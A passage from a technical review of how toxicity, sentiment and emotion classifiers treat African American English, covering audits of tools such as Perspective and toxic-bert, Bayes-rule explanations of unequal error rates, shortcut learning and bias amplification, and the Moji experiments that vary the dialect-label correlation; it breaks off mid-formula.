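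This comparison is more informative for the corpora in which the word alone did not determine the classification. Among tweets with the n-word spelling, the Waseem and Hovy classifier labeled 14.7 percent of AAE users' tweets and 10.0 percent of SAE users' tweets as sexist. For the classifier trained on the activists' labels, the figures were 4.0 percent and 2.6 percent. Something else in the AAE tweets must have raised the score, which could have been another swear word or a harmless feature such as a spelling.

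Davidson and colleagues' figures also show roughly how much of the overall difference comes from the two words. The n-word spelling appears in 2.25 percent of AAE users' tweets, and the Davidson classifier labeled 57.8 percent of those hate speech, which is 1.3 percent of all AAE users' tweets. The same calculation for SAE users gives 0.1 percent, so this spelling accounts for about 1.2 of the 3 percentage points between the groups for "hate speech". For "offensive", both words together account for only about 2 of the 10.8 points. Most of that difference comes from other words or from something besides swearing.

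Harris and colleagues tried to separate the two by editing tweets. They trained classifiers on the Davidson corpus and on about half of the Founta corpus, using BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text. They applied the classifiers to 50,000 tweets with an estimated AAE probability of at least 0.9, then picked out those with swear words and used a program to replace each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning. This produced about 6,000 pairs of original and edited tweets.

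| Classifier and label | Original tweets (%) | Edited tweets (%) | All 50,000 AAE tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 96.2 | 64.1 | 28.5 |
| Davidson, hate speech | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Founta, abusive | 67.8 | 51.0 | 19.9 |
| Founta, hateful | 27.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The swear words affect the labels. Replacing "these bitches" with "these people" in one tweet changed one classifier's label from "offensive" to "normal" and the other's from "hateful" to "normal". But the Davidson classifier still labeled almost two thirds of the edited tweets offensive, more than twice the share among AAE tweets in general.

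Imperfect editing is part of the reason. Harris and colleagues checked 50 edited tweets by hand and found that only 78 percent had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Some replacements were still mildly rude, such as "butt" for "ass", and a few hundred tweets got a harsher label after editing. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the study and broadly confirmed that swear words affect the classification, but the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacements.

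To test the role of grammar, Harris and colleagues listed words and phrases typical of AAE in four grammatical categories and looked for tweets that contained them. One category covers the "be" in "he be working out", and another covers "ain't" and similar forms. The Davidson classifier labeled between 25.4 and 28.7 percent of the tweets in each category offensive, compared with 28.5 percent of all the AAE tweets. The Founta classifier's figures for "abusive" were just as close together. Harris and colleagues conclude that these four kinds of grammar have little to do with the classification.

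That conclusion holds only within AAE. All 50,000 tweets were strongly AAE, so Harris and colleagues compared AAE tweets that had a listed form with AAE tweets in general, many of which have other features of the dialect. They did not test what would happen if someone rewrote the same tweets with SAE grammar, but they recommend doing so in future work. Some entries on the list, such as "bitches be", also combine grammar with a swear word, and one category had only 138 tweets.

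Dorn and colleagues found signs that grammar may affect emotion recognition, a related task. They used regressions to estimate how strongly each AAE feature was related to the labels that four models gave to their Los Angeles tweets. The strongest feature was "ass" used as a pronoun or for emphasis, with an average coefficient of 0.24. The n-word came next at 0.20, followed closely by verb forms such as "she walk" at 0.19. These averages leave out coefficients that were not statistically significant, which makes each feature look more influential than it is. Also, two of the four models were general-purpose language models.

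Using a dialect model to choose AAE tweets makes it even harder to separate dialect from vocabulary, because the model responds to some of the same swear words as the classifiers. Davidson and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting users by the average of all their tweets, which brings in tweets with few dialect markers, while Harris and colleagues selected individual tweets.

### Sentiment and emotion tools

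Many researchers and companies download a classifier or pay for access to one instead of training their own. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compares six such tools on AAE. Three rate sentiment. VADER and TextBlob use word lists and hand-written rules, while Flair was trained on labelled examples. The other three, Perspective, Detoxify and a variant called Detoxify Unbiased, were trained to rate toxicity.

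In one of their examples, which contains no swear word, Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24. Detoxify's score rose from 0.03 to 0.76. VADER and TextBlob rated both versions as neutral. The example is hand-picked, but it shows that spelling alone can change a score a lot.

In a broader test, Resende and colleagues counted how many of more than 1,800 entries from a dictionary of African American expressions appeared in each text. The texts were 500 tweets, the captions of 634 YouTube film reviews, and two collections of interviews, one with African American speakers and one with white speakers from Ohio. They then estimated how the count affected each tool's score, controlling for features such as swearing, slang and parts of speech.

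Perspective and Detoxify gave higher toxicity scores to tweets with more African American English expressions, but the effect was small compared with that of swearing. Perspective's coefficient was 0.22 for the expressions and 0.86 for swear words, with both counts scaled from 0 to 1. Among the sentiment tools, only VADER rated tweets with more of the expressions significantly more negative, by 0.09. Flair showed no effect in the tweets, but it rated interview sentences with more of the expressions as clearly more negative.

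Resende and colleagues conclude that rule-based tools are less biased than learned ones, and suggest that this is because people write their rules by hand. But a word list cannot score a spelling that is not on it, so VADER may treat "fuhgit" fairly only because it ignores the word. A tool that ignores much of AAE would also miss happiness and anger expressed in it, and their study did not measure accuracy.

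The count of expressions is also a weak measure of dialect. The white speakers' interviews contained more of the dictionary's expressions (480 per interview) than the African American speakers' (434). Many of them must be ordinary English words with a special meaning in AAE. This weakens what looks like the study's most striking result. Resende and colleagues looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more of the expressions in 77 percent of the pairs and fewer in 12 percent. In the film reviews, the figures were 48 and 37 percent. If white speakers use the expressions just as often, these results reflect how certain words are scored more than how AAE is scored.

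Dorn and colleagues had a better measure of dialect and better labels. Only African American AAE speakers labeled the emotions in the tweets with many AAE features, so repeating outsiders' mistakes did not improve a classifier's score. They tested SpanEmo, an emotion classifier that social scientists often use. Among tweets without anger, it wrongly found anger in 25 percent of those with few AAE features and 60 percent of those with many. It also missed joy 1.8 times as often in the tweets with many AAE features. A second emotion classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, had a false positive rate for anger 2.3 times as high on AAE.

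The rates are high partly because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever a classifier gave it a score of at least 0.05. Different people also labelled the two groups of tweets, which could create a gap on its own. For anger, this should have narrowed the gap, because the AAE speakers saw more anger than the other annotators did, and the more anger the labels contain, the fewer of a classifier's anger predictions count as false. The gap for disgust is less certain, because the AAE speakers saw less disgust in these tweets than the others did.

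### Toxicity classifiers in use

Researchers have examined Perspective more often than any other tool. In December 2018, Sap and colleagues tested it on pairs of phrases that AAE speakers would consider equally harmless. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent. Perspective's scores for tweets correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson corpus and 0.45 in the Founta corpus.

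In 100,000 random tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, the correlation was only 0.06, and in the survey collection the correlation with being African American was 0.04. Most random tweets contain nothing that would raise a toxicity score, whatever the dialect, so the correlation over all tweets can be weak even when the difference is large among the few that contain such content. The figures from the corpora therefore exaggerate the effect on everyday tweets.

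Resende and colleagues found that Perspective still treated AAE expressions differently several years later. The top fifth of tweets without such expressions scored about 0.25 or more, while the top fifth of tweets with at least one scored about 0.55 or more. A platform that flagged everything above 0.5 would have flagged more than a fifth of the tweets with AAE expressions and less than a fifth of those without.

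Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a free classifier from Unitary. It is a version of BERT trained on comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. Ghimire used Blodgett and colleagues' data to select 10,000 AAE and 10,000 SAE tweets, each with a dialect probability above 80 percent, and averaged the scores.

| Score | AAE tweets | SAE tweets |
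|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Obscene | 0.186 | 0.077 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The AAE tweets scored almost twice as high for toxicity and nearly nine times as high for identity hate (hatred of a group such as a race or religion). Scores for threats hardly differed. This pattern would make sense if toxic-bert reacts mainly to swear words and the n-word, but Ghimire did not test which words were responsible.

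Half of the AAE tweets had a toxicity score of about 0.05 or less, so a minority with high scores must have pulled the average up to 0.279. Ghimire found that a larger share of AAE than SAE tweets scored above almost every cut-off he tried. He calls this share the false positive rate because he assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, though he acknowledges that some may not have been. Without toxicity labels, there is no way to tell how many tweets were flagged by mistake.

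In a larger audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) had such labels but did not examine dialect. They sent more than five million queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to Perspective, and sorted the texts by the group each was about. The services tended to flag too much harmless content about Black people and also flagged reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or neutral way.

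Both problems could affect AAE writers, since the "-a" spelling of the n-word is a reclaimed slur and Black people often write about being Black. But an SAE sentence that mentions Black people tests something different from an AAE sentence about the weather. A service could fix how it scores the word "black", for example by adding harmless sentences that contain it to the training data, and still give "Cant fuhgit you" a high score.

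None of these audits changed a classifier's training data, so they cannot show why AAE gets higher scores. Davidson and colleagues point to AAE tweets with swear words that appear under toxic labels. Resende and colleagues think the training data contain too few AAE expressions in texts labelled harmless. Ghimire suggests that AAE is so rare in the training data that a model groups the dialect's unfamiliar forms with other unusual language, such as profanity. This explanation does not require a link between AAE and the toxic label. He did not measure how often AAE appeared in toxic-bert's training comments or which labels it had there, and all three explanations predict the higher scores he found.

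## How does a classifier turn the correlation into unequal errors?

A classifier trained on skewed data can treat two dialects differently even if the training procedure works perfectly. When dialect and label are correlated in the training set, dialect is evidence about the label, and a classifier that ignored it would make more mistakes on that set. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the effect.

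In the earlier table of 100,000 tweets, with classes of equal size and a stereotyping ratio of 0.8, the odds that a tweet is happy start at 4 to 1 if it is in AAE and 1 to 4 if it is in SAE. Suppose a tweet's wording is twice as common among sad tweets as among happy ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "happy" are halved, to 2 to 1 for the AAE tweet and 1 to 8 for the SAE tweet, or probabilities of 67 and 11 percent. A classifier that picks the likelier label would call the AAE tweet happy and the SAE tweet sad, although the wording is equally strong evidence of sadness in both.

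Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For any ratio r:

log-odds of "happy" in AAE = evidence in the wording + log(r/(1 − r))

log-odds of "happy" in SAE = evidence in the wording − log(r/(1 − r))

The evidence in the wording is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the words in a happy tweet divided by their probability in a sad tweet of the same dialect. The classifier adds a term for dialect to this evidence and chooses "happy" when the total is above zero. At r = 0.5 the dialect term is zero, so dialect makes no difference. At r = 0.8 the term is log 4, or about 1.39.

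A logistic regression also adds up numbers to get log-odds, so it can easily learn this shift. It only has to give small positive weights to spellings such as "sumn" and "talmbout", which don't indicate the writer's mood, and it can learn these weights without dialect tags.

The same reasoning applies to toxicity labels, where the classes differ in size. In the invented keyword search described earlier, annotators who counted all swearing as offensive gave that label to 50 of 70 AAE tweets and 15 of 35 SAE tweets. The starting odds of "offensive" are therefore 2.5 in AAE and 0.75 in SAE. When the wording of two tweets is equally strong evidence of offensiveness, the odds are 3.3 times as high for the one in AAE. This pushes errors in the direction that Sap and colleagues found in real corpora.

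### A worked example

The size of the gap that the shift produces depends on how clearly the wording indicates sentiment. The calculation below is idealised and does not come from an experiment. It assumes that the evidence in the wording follows a bell curve with variance d², centred on d²/2 for happy tweets and on −d²/2 for sad ones, and that the curves are the same in both dialects. A larger d means clearer wording.

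Without a skew, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Ravfogel and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.76 on Moji at r = 0.5, which corresponds to a d of about 1.41. The true positive rate for happy tweets is then

Φ(d/2 + log(r/(1 − r))/d) in AAE, and

Φ(d/2 − log(r/(1 − r))/d) in SAE.

| Ratio r | Shift in log-odds | TPR, happy AAE tweets | TPR, happy SAE tweets | Gap |
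|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

For sad tweets, the two columns swap values. At r = 0.8, the classifier recognises fewer than 40% of happy SAE tweets, which is worse than random guessing, even though it makes the best possible use of its training data.

The gap is also the share of happy tweets that would be labelled "happy" in AAE and "sad" in SAE. At r = 0.8, these are the tweets whose wording favours one label by less than 4 to 1. Dialect can decide the label of an ambiguous tweet such as "back at it again", but not of a clearly happy one such as "best day of my life". If wording alone were clear enough for 95 percent accuracy, the gap at r = 0.8 would be only about 0.09. But tweets are short, and those in Moji have had their emoji removed, so many are ambiguous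 enough for dialect to decide the label.

### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data that has the same skew as the training data. At r = 0.8, 80 percent of the test tweets have the expected pairing of dialect and label (happy AAE or sad SAE). The idealised classifier gets 95 percent of those right and 39 percent of the others, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.39, or about 0.84. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of dialect and label, the same classifier would score about 0.67.

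Two experiments on Moji show the same split. In both, the classifier was a small network on top of DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained to predict emoji from millions of tweets.

| Ratio r | Calculated accuracy, skewed test set | Accuracy in Ravfogel and colleagues | Calculated accuracy, balanced test set | F-score in Subramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
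| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose as the training data became more skewed, which would be hard to explain unless the test tweets were skewed in the same way. Subramanian and colleagues tested on a balanced set, and the F-score, which combines false alarms and misses, fell. In the idealised example, the F-score equals accuracy because the errors are symmetrical. The real decline was about half the one calculated for that example, so their classifier probably relied on dialect less than an ideal classifier that knew every tweet's dialect would.

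A developer comparing a classifier that ignores dialect with one that uses it would see scores of 0.76 and 0.84 on the skewed test set and pick the second, which is biased. Training favors the biased classifier even before this comparison, because it lowers a loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label. Under the usual logarithmic loss, guessing 50 percent for every tweet gives a loss of 0.69 per tweet. A classifier that used only the dialect could cut this to 0.50 at r = 0.8.

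Tuning a model can also increase its reliance on the wrong feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression on data with two kinds of features. Core features determine the answer, apart from random noise. Spurious features, such as the blue background in pictures of boats, are correlated with the core features but add no information of their own. With plenty of data and no restriction on the weights, the regression hardly used the spurious features.

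Developers often add regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting noise. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest loss on similarly skewed test data lies in a range where the model's reliance on spurious features is above zero and rises with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty only on skewed data may therefore end up with a model that depends more on dialect than an untuned one. Bombari and Mondelli also proved that a simplified kind of very large network behaves as if it had such a penalty even when nobody adds one.

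### The dialect has to be readable

The worked example assumes that the classifier always identifies the dialect correctly, but a real one has to infer it from the words. Elazar and Goldberg's network, trained to do this, was right 83.9 percent of the time. If the idealised classifier had only that accuracy, and had it on every tweet, the best shift at r = 0.8 would drop from 1.39 to 0.87. Some tweets would also be shifted in the wrong direction, and the gap would shrink from 0.56 to about 0.25.

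This version of the example predicts a score of 0.72 on a balanced test set, which is what Subramanian and colleagues found, but 0.80 on a skewed one, where Ravfogel and colleagues measured 0.84. No single assumption about dialect recognition fits both experiments, so the close agreement in the table is partly luck. The example explains the direction of the changes better than their size.

It also leaves out another likely source of error. If a classifier extracts less usable evidence from the wording of AAE tweets than of SAE tweets, perhaps because its encoder was trained on little AAE, it would make unequal errors even at r = 0.5. At higher ratios, it would rely on the dialect more heavily for AAE tweets.

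### Does a classifier reproduce the correlation or amplify it?

In the worked example with perfect knowledge of dialect and r = 0.8, 80 percent of AAE tweets are labeled happy, but the classifier predicts that 88.5 percent are. For SAE tweets, the labeled share is 20 percent and the predicted share is 11.5 percent. The gap between the dialects therefore grows from 60 percentage points in the labels to 77 in the predictions, an effect researchers call bias amplification.

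The errors become unequal because the classifier has to assign each tweet a single label. Every tweet with a 60 percent chance of being happy gets the label "happy". If someone averaged the probabilities instead of counting the labels, the share for AAE would be 80 percent. A platform that removes every post scoring above a cut-off makes the same kind of all-or-nothing decision.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved a general version of this result for data that follow the same bell curves. Even the best possible classifier predicts the more common class too often, and the excess grows as the other evidence gets weaker. They consider this part of the bias unavoidable, since any correction would lower accuracy. But correction lowers accuracy only on test data with the same skew. In the worked example, removing the shift would raise accuracy on a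 balanced test set from 0.67 to 0.76. Leino, Black and colleagues also found similar excesses in real data, including a diabetes dataset where 66 percent of cases belonged to the larger class and a simple classifier predicted that class 8 percentage points too often.

The best-known measurements of this amplification come from photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a system to name the activity in a picture and the people and things involved in it. Men were the cooks in 33 percent of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16 percent of the system's predictions. Across 212 activities, the predicted gender balance was more lopsided than the training data by an average of 5 percentage points, though fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. For activities where one gender made up at least 70 percent of the training examples,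 the average was 7.2 points. The system had to predict gender as part of its answer, whereas dialect is only part of a sentiment classifier's input.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran a closer parallel to the Moji experiments in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They created two groups of images by inverting some pictures, and controlled how often each group appeared under each of two labels. They found no amplification when group and label were uncorrelated, and a perfect correlation could not be amplified further. Between these extremes, their networks usually exaggerated the correlation, most strongly early in training.

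At a setting equivalent to r = 0.8, the networks quickly became accurate on images with the expected pairing of group and label, but their accuracy on the rest started very low and rose slowly. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network had to recognise inversion and the object in the picture defined the group, the early predictions were less skewed than the data. They then blended two pictures, one showing the class and one the group. The correlation was weaker in the predictions than in the data when the class picture was clearer, and became stronger than in the data once the group picture was more visible.

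*Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) reports a similar result for photographs. Amplification of gender correlations rose with the size of the person in the picture, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.94 on two measures. A person who fills the frame is easier to identify as a man or a woman.

On Moji, dialect seems easier to recognise than sentiment, with roughly 84 percent accuracy against 76. By Hall and colleagues' account, classifiers trained on Moji should therefore amplify the correlation. The worked example suggests that easier dialect recognition may not be enough to cause amplification. With 84 percent dialect accuracy and r = 0.8, the idealised classifier would call about 76 percent of AAE tweets happy, slightly fewer than the true 80 percent. It would still produce a TPR gap of 0.25, so a classifier can understate the correlation overall and still treat the two dialects very unequally.

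Amplification can have causes other than a correlation between group and label. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examines automated scoring of work by English language learners and measures how much the gap in high scores between learners and other students widens from the human labels to the model's predictions. It attributes the widening to the small number of learners in the training data. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines amplification differently, as a larger difference in error between groups when one model is trained on both than when each group has its own model. It finds that this can happen even if the groups are the same size and the data contain no spurious correlation. In its theory, the outcome depends partly on regularisation and on when training stops.

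### Why training favours features that are easy to learn

Bayes' rule explains why a classifier uses dialect when the wording leaves the label in doubt. If the wording always determined the label, the best classifier would ignore dialect. Some toxicity labels might be closer to this case, since a reader who knows the dialect can often tell a friendly remark from an insult. Even for those labels, a trained classifier may use dialect.

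Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with artificial data in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. One feature always gave the correct label. A second, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, but its values were ten times as large. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features, most of them noise, and it reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time, accuracy stayed below 40 percent, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

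Standard training tends towards the smallest weights that separate the two classes by a given margin. A feature with large values needs only a small weight, so the model can use the shortcut to classify the 90 percent of examples that fit it while keeping its weights small. It can then handle the other 10 percent by memorising their noise, which doesn't help on new examples. When Puli and colleagues changed the loss so that it no longer favoured ever larger margins, models relied less on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. This is good evidence that the training objective causes part of the problem, in addition to any real information the shortcut carries.

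*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) is a theoretical study of the order in which a small neural network learns. The network was trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples. The correct label depended on two inputs in combination, and neither predicted it alone. The words in "not bad" and "not good" work somewhat like this. A third input, the shortcut, usually matched the label on its own.

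LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If nearly all the training examples fit the shortcut, the network gets almost all of those right and almost all of the exceptions wrong. This happens even when there is enough data that the network could have learned the true rule had the shortcut been absent. Once the network can classify most examples correctly using the shortcut, those examples produce little loss, so the training signal to learn anything else is weak.

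For weaker correlations, they offer simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof. The network could eventually learn the true rule, but it also kept the shortcut, in a separate set of neurons. In the simplified calculation, before the true rule has any influence, the shortcut's contribution to the log-odds settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. For a stereotyping ratio of r, λ is 1 − r, so this equals the log(r/(1 − r)) from Bayes' rule. Their formula also implies that the true rule begins to grow about five times as fast with 20 percent exceptions as with 1 percent.

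Image classifiers can learn in the same order. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked a classifier learning to tell land birds from water birds, most of them photographed against matching backgrounds. The part of its output due to the background settled much sooner than the part due to the bird. The paper also proves, for a simplified network, that this happens if the spurious feature is common enough and stronger than the real one.

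Longer training can help with the exceptions, but the improvement may be slow. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, trained an image classifier on a majority group alone, then continued on the full dataset, about 3 percent of which came from a minority group. On average, the classifier needed 469 passes through the data to approach a solution that accounted for both groups, although that solution's weights differed from the starting ones by only 0.6 percent. Their theory concerns small groups, not correlations with labels. In skewed sentiment data, happy SAE tweets and sad AAE tweets together correspond to the minority, but at r = 0.8 they make up 20 percent of the set, so the delay would probably be much shorter.

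These theories fit dialect fairly well. A classifier can recognize many AAE markers from single words, but it needs the rest of the sentence to tell whether "his ass" is an insult. However, none of these experiments varied dialect, and the choice of training algorithm affects the results. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and is the usual choice for training language models. On artificial data with a simple spurious feature and a complex real one, the network trained with Adam learned more of the real feature and less of the spurious one. A text classifier trained with Adam may therefore depend on dialect less than the SGD results suggest.

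## What happens when only the strength of the correlation is changed?

Nearly everyone who has varied the correlation between dialect and label, and left the rest of the training data alone, used Moji.

Elazar and Goldberg built the first version from Blodgett and colleagues' tweets. They accepted both emoji and typed faces such as ":)" or ":(" as labels, and dropped duplicates and tweets with fewer than three tokens (words or symbols). That left 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development. Most later papers use a version with 100,000 tweets for training, 8,000 for tuning and 8,000 for testing.

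The experiment itself has four steps:

1. Sort the tweets into four cells: happy AAE, happy SAE, sad AAE and sad SAE.
2. Choose a stereotyping ratio r. Draw r × 50,000 tweets from each of the happy AAE and sad SAE cells, and (1 − r) × 50,000 from each of the other two. At r = 0.5, every cell supplies 25,000 tweets. At r = 0.8, two cells supply 40,000 each and two supply 10,000.
3. Train the same kind of classifier in the same way on each set.
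4. Run each classifier on test tweets and measure its TPR gap.

Every training set has the same number of tweets with each label and in each dialect, and a tweet keeps the same label in every set. So if the gap differs between ratios, this can't be because one set had less AAE, more happy tweets or stricter labels.

### From 50:50 to 80:20

Elazar and Goldberg studied how much a sentiment classifier's encoder retains about the writer. They compared only two settings, balanced and 80:20, and did not measure the gap. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet one word at a time and outputs a list of 300 numbers. A small second network used those numbers to classify the tweet.

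After training the classifier, they trained a separate "attacker" network to predict the writer's group from the 300 numbers alone. Leakage is the attacker's accuracy, and 50 percent is no better than chance. They always trained and tested the attacker on balanced data. On skewed data, it could have scored well by detecting sentiment and predicting the group that usually goes with it.

They also tried a second task, in which they deleted the "@" names from tweets and predicted whether each tweet had mentioned another user. For gender and age, they used a different collection of tweets by 436 people whose details came from LinkedIn profiles. In the table, "Race" refers to the dialect tag.

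| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy, balanced (%) | Task accuracy, 80:20 (%) | Leakage, balanced (%) | Leakage, 80:20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4 | 79.5 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Mention | Race | 81.2 | 86.0 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5 | 76.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Mention | Age | 74.7 | 77.5 | 59.4 | 59.7 |

The sentiment encoder kept some information about dialect even when dialect did not help predict the label, and it kept much more with the 80:20 skew. A network trained directly to recognise dialect reached 83.9 percent accuracy, so the skew raised leakage almost halfway from its level on balanced data to that figure.

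The rise in sentiment accuracy from 67.4 to 79.5 percent suggests how useful dialect was as a cue. Suppose a classifier recognised dialect correctly 83.9 percent of the time and, based only on that, labelled every apparent AAE tweet happy and every apparent SAE tweet sad. On tweets with an 80:20 skew, it would be right about 70 percent of the time, more often than the balanced classifier, which relied on the mood of the words.

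Gender and age are harder to recognise from a tweet. Networks trained directly to predict them reached only 67.7 and 64.8 percent accuracy, and the skew also had less effect. Age leakage barely changed, and accuracy on the mention task fell slightly when gender was skewed. This fits the idea that a classifier exploits a correlation only to the extent that it can detect the attribute.

Leakage is indirect evidence, though, because an encoder can carry information about dialect that the deciding network doesn't use. Showing that the classifier treats the two groups differently requires counting its errors on each group.

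### The gap at each ratio

Ravfogel and colleagues counted the errors at four ratios. They replaced the LSTM with the DeepMoji encoder and put a network with one hidden layer on top. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had recovered the dialect from DeepMoji's output with 84.7 percent accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues tested the same four ratios with the same encoder. Shao, Ziser and Cohen tested them again in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022), using Ravfogel and colleagues' code as a baseline for their own method of removing information about the writer.

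Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, used a different encoder, Llama 2, a general-purpose language model with seven billion parameters. They represented each tweet by the numbers in the model's last hidden state, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers at each of ten ratios from 0.5 to 0.95.

The table gives the gap for the unmodified classifier in each study. Subramanian and colleagues report fairness (0.87, 0.79, 0.70 and 0.61) instead of the gap, so their column shows 1 minus each figure.

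| Ratio r | Correlation | Ravfogel and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.064 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.078 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.113 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.134 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | – | – | – | 0.165 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | – | – | – | 0.193 |

The gap grows at every step in every column of the table. Among the ratios left out of the table, Singh and colleagues report one small reversal, where the gap falls from 0.113 at a ratio of 0.7 to 0.108 at 0.75.

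The three studies with DeepMoji report gaps of different sizes, but in all three the gap grows by 0.26 between r = 0.5 and r = 0.8, or a little under 0.09 for each 0.1 added to the ratio. For the idealised classifier that recognises dialect 83.9 percent of the time, the gap grows from zero to about 0.25 over the same range, so the rise in the three studies is about as large as Bayes' rule predicts. Dialect and label are uncorrelated at r = 0.5, so the gap that already exists there must have some other cause.

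Han and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier five times at r = 0.8 and measured an average accuracy of 72.5 percent on a balanced test set, with a gap of 0.39. If the error rates for happy and sad tweets are the same with the dialects reversed, the classifier correctly labels about 92 percent of the tweets that fit the training pattern (happy AAE and sad SAE) but only about 53 percent of those that don't (happy SAE and sad AAE), which is little better than chance.

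### Why the studies get different numbers

The papers may report different gaps partly because they use different formulas. Subramanian and colleagues average the gaps for happy and sad tweets. Han and colleagues and Singh and colleagues use the root mean square, which gives the same result if the two gaps are equally large and a higher one if they aren't. At r = 0.8, both methods give 0.39 with DeepMoji, so the choice hardly matters on these data. Ravfogel and colleagues define the gap for one class at a time but report a single figure for each ratio, so it is unclear how they combined the classes.

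The test sets differ too. Subramanian, Shao and Han and their colleagues all used test sets with equal numbers in the four cells. Ravfogel and colleagues and Singh and colleagues do not say what mix they used, but their rising accuracy suggests a skewed one. There is a way to check this. If the test set has the ratio r, then

accuracy on the skewed set = accuracy on a balanced set + (r − 0.5) × average gap

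At r = 0.8, Ravfogel and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.84 and a gap of 0.45, which implies a balanced accuracy of about 0.71, close to the 0.72 that Shao and colleagues measured. Singh and colleagues report that accuracy rises from 0.845 at r = 0.5 to 0.907 at r = 0.95, but the same calculation shows balanced accuracy falling to about 0.82, in line with the studies that used balanced test sets.

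The mix of the test set should not change the gap, however, because each true positive rate comes from a single cell. A skewed test set only makes the estimates for the small cells less precise. Luck in training is also unlikely to explain Ravfogel and colleagues' higher gaps. The standard deviation across Han and colleagues' five runs was 0.011, while Ravfogel and colleagues' figures differ from the other two DeepMoji series by 0.05 to 0.08. Different test tweets or training settings may be responsible. Whatever the reason, it adds roughly the same amount at every ratio, so it has little effect on the estimated rise.

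Singh and colleagues' smaller gaps are harder to explain. From r = 0.5 to r = 0.8, their gap grew by 0.07, about a quarter of the rise with DeepMoji. One likely reason is that Llama 2 classifies mood more accurately, so fewer tweets are ambiguous enough for dialect to determine the predicted label. Its accuracy at r = 0.5 was 84.5 percent, compared with 76 percent for DeepMoji. In the idealised calculation with perfect knowledge of dialect, that improvement would reduce the gap at r = 0.8 from 0.56 to about 0.32. This reduction of roughly 40 percent is much smaller than the difference between the studies.

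The rest may come from the logistic regression, which has no hidden layer and can use only the dialect information that a weighted sum of Llama 2's numbers captures. The paper's appendix puts accuracy at r = 0.5 at 84.5 percent, but its main text puts it at 75.9 percent. If the main text is right, mood could be predicted no better from Llama 2's numbers than from DeepMoji's, and the explanation based on clearer wording fails.

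### Class balance, and ratios below 0.5

Han and colleagues wanted to vary the make-up of a training set with a single number. They did it by mixing two distributions:

P′(y, z) = (1 − α) P(y, z) + α Q(y, z)

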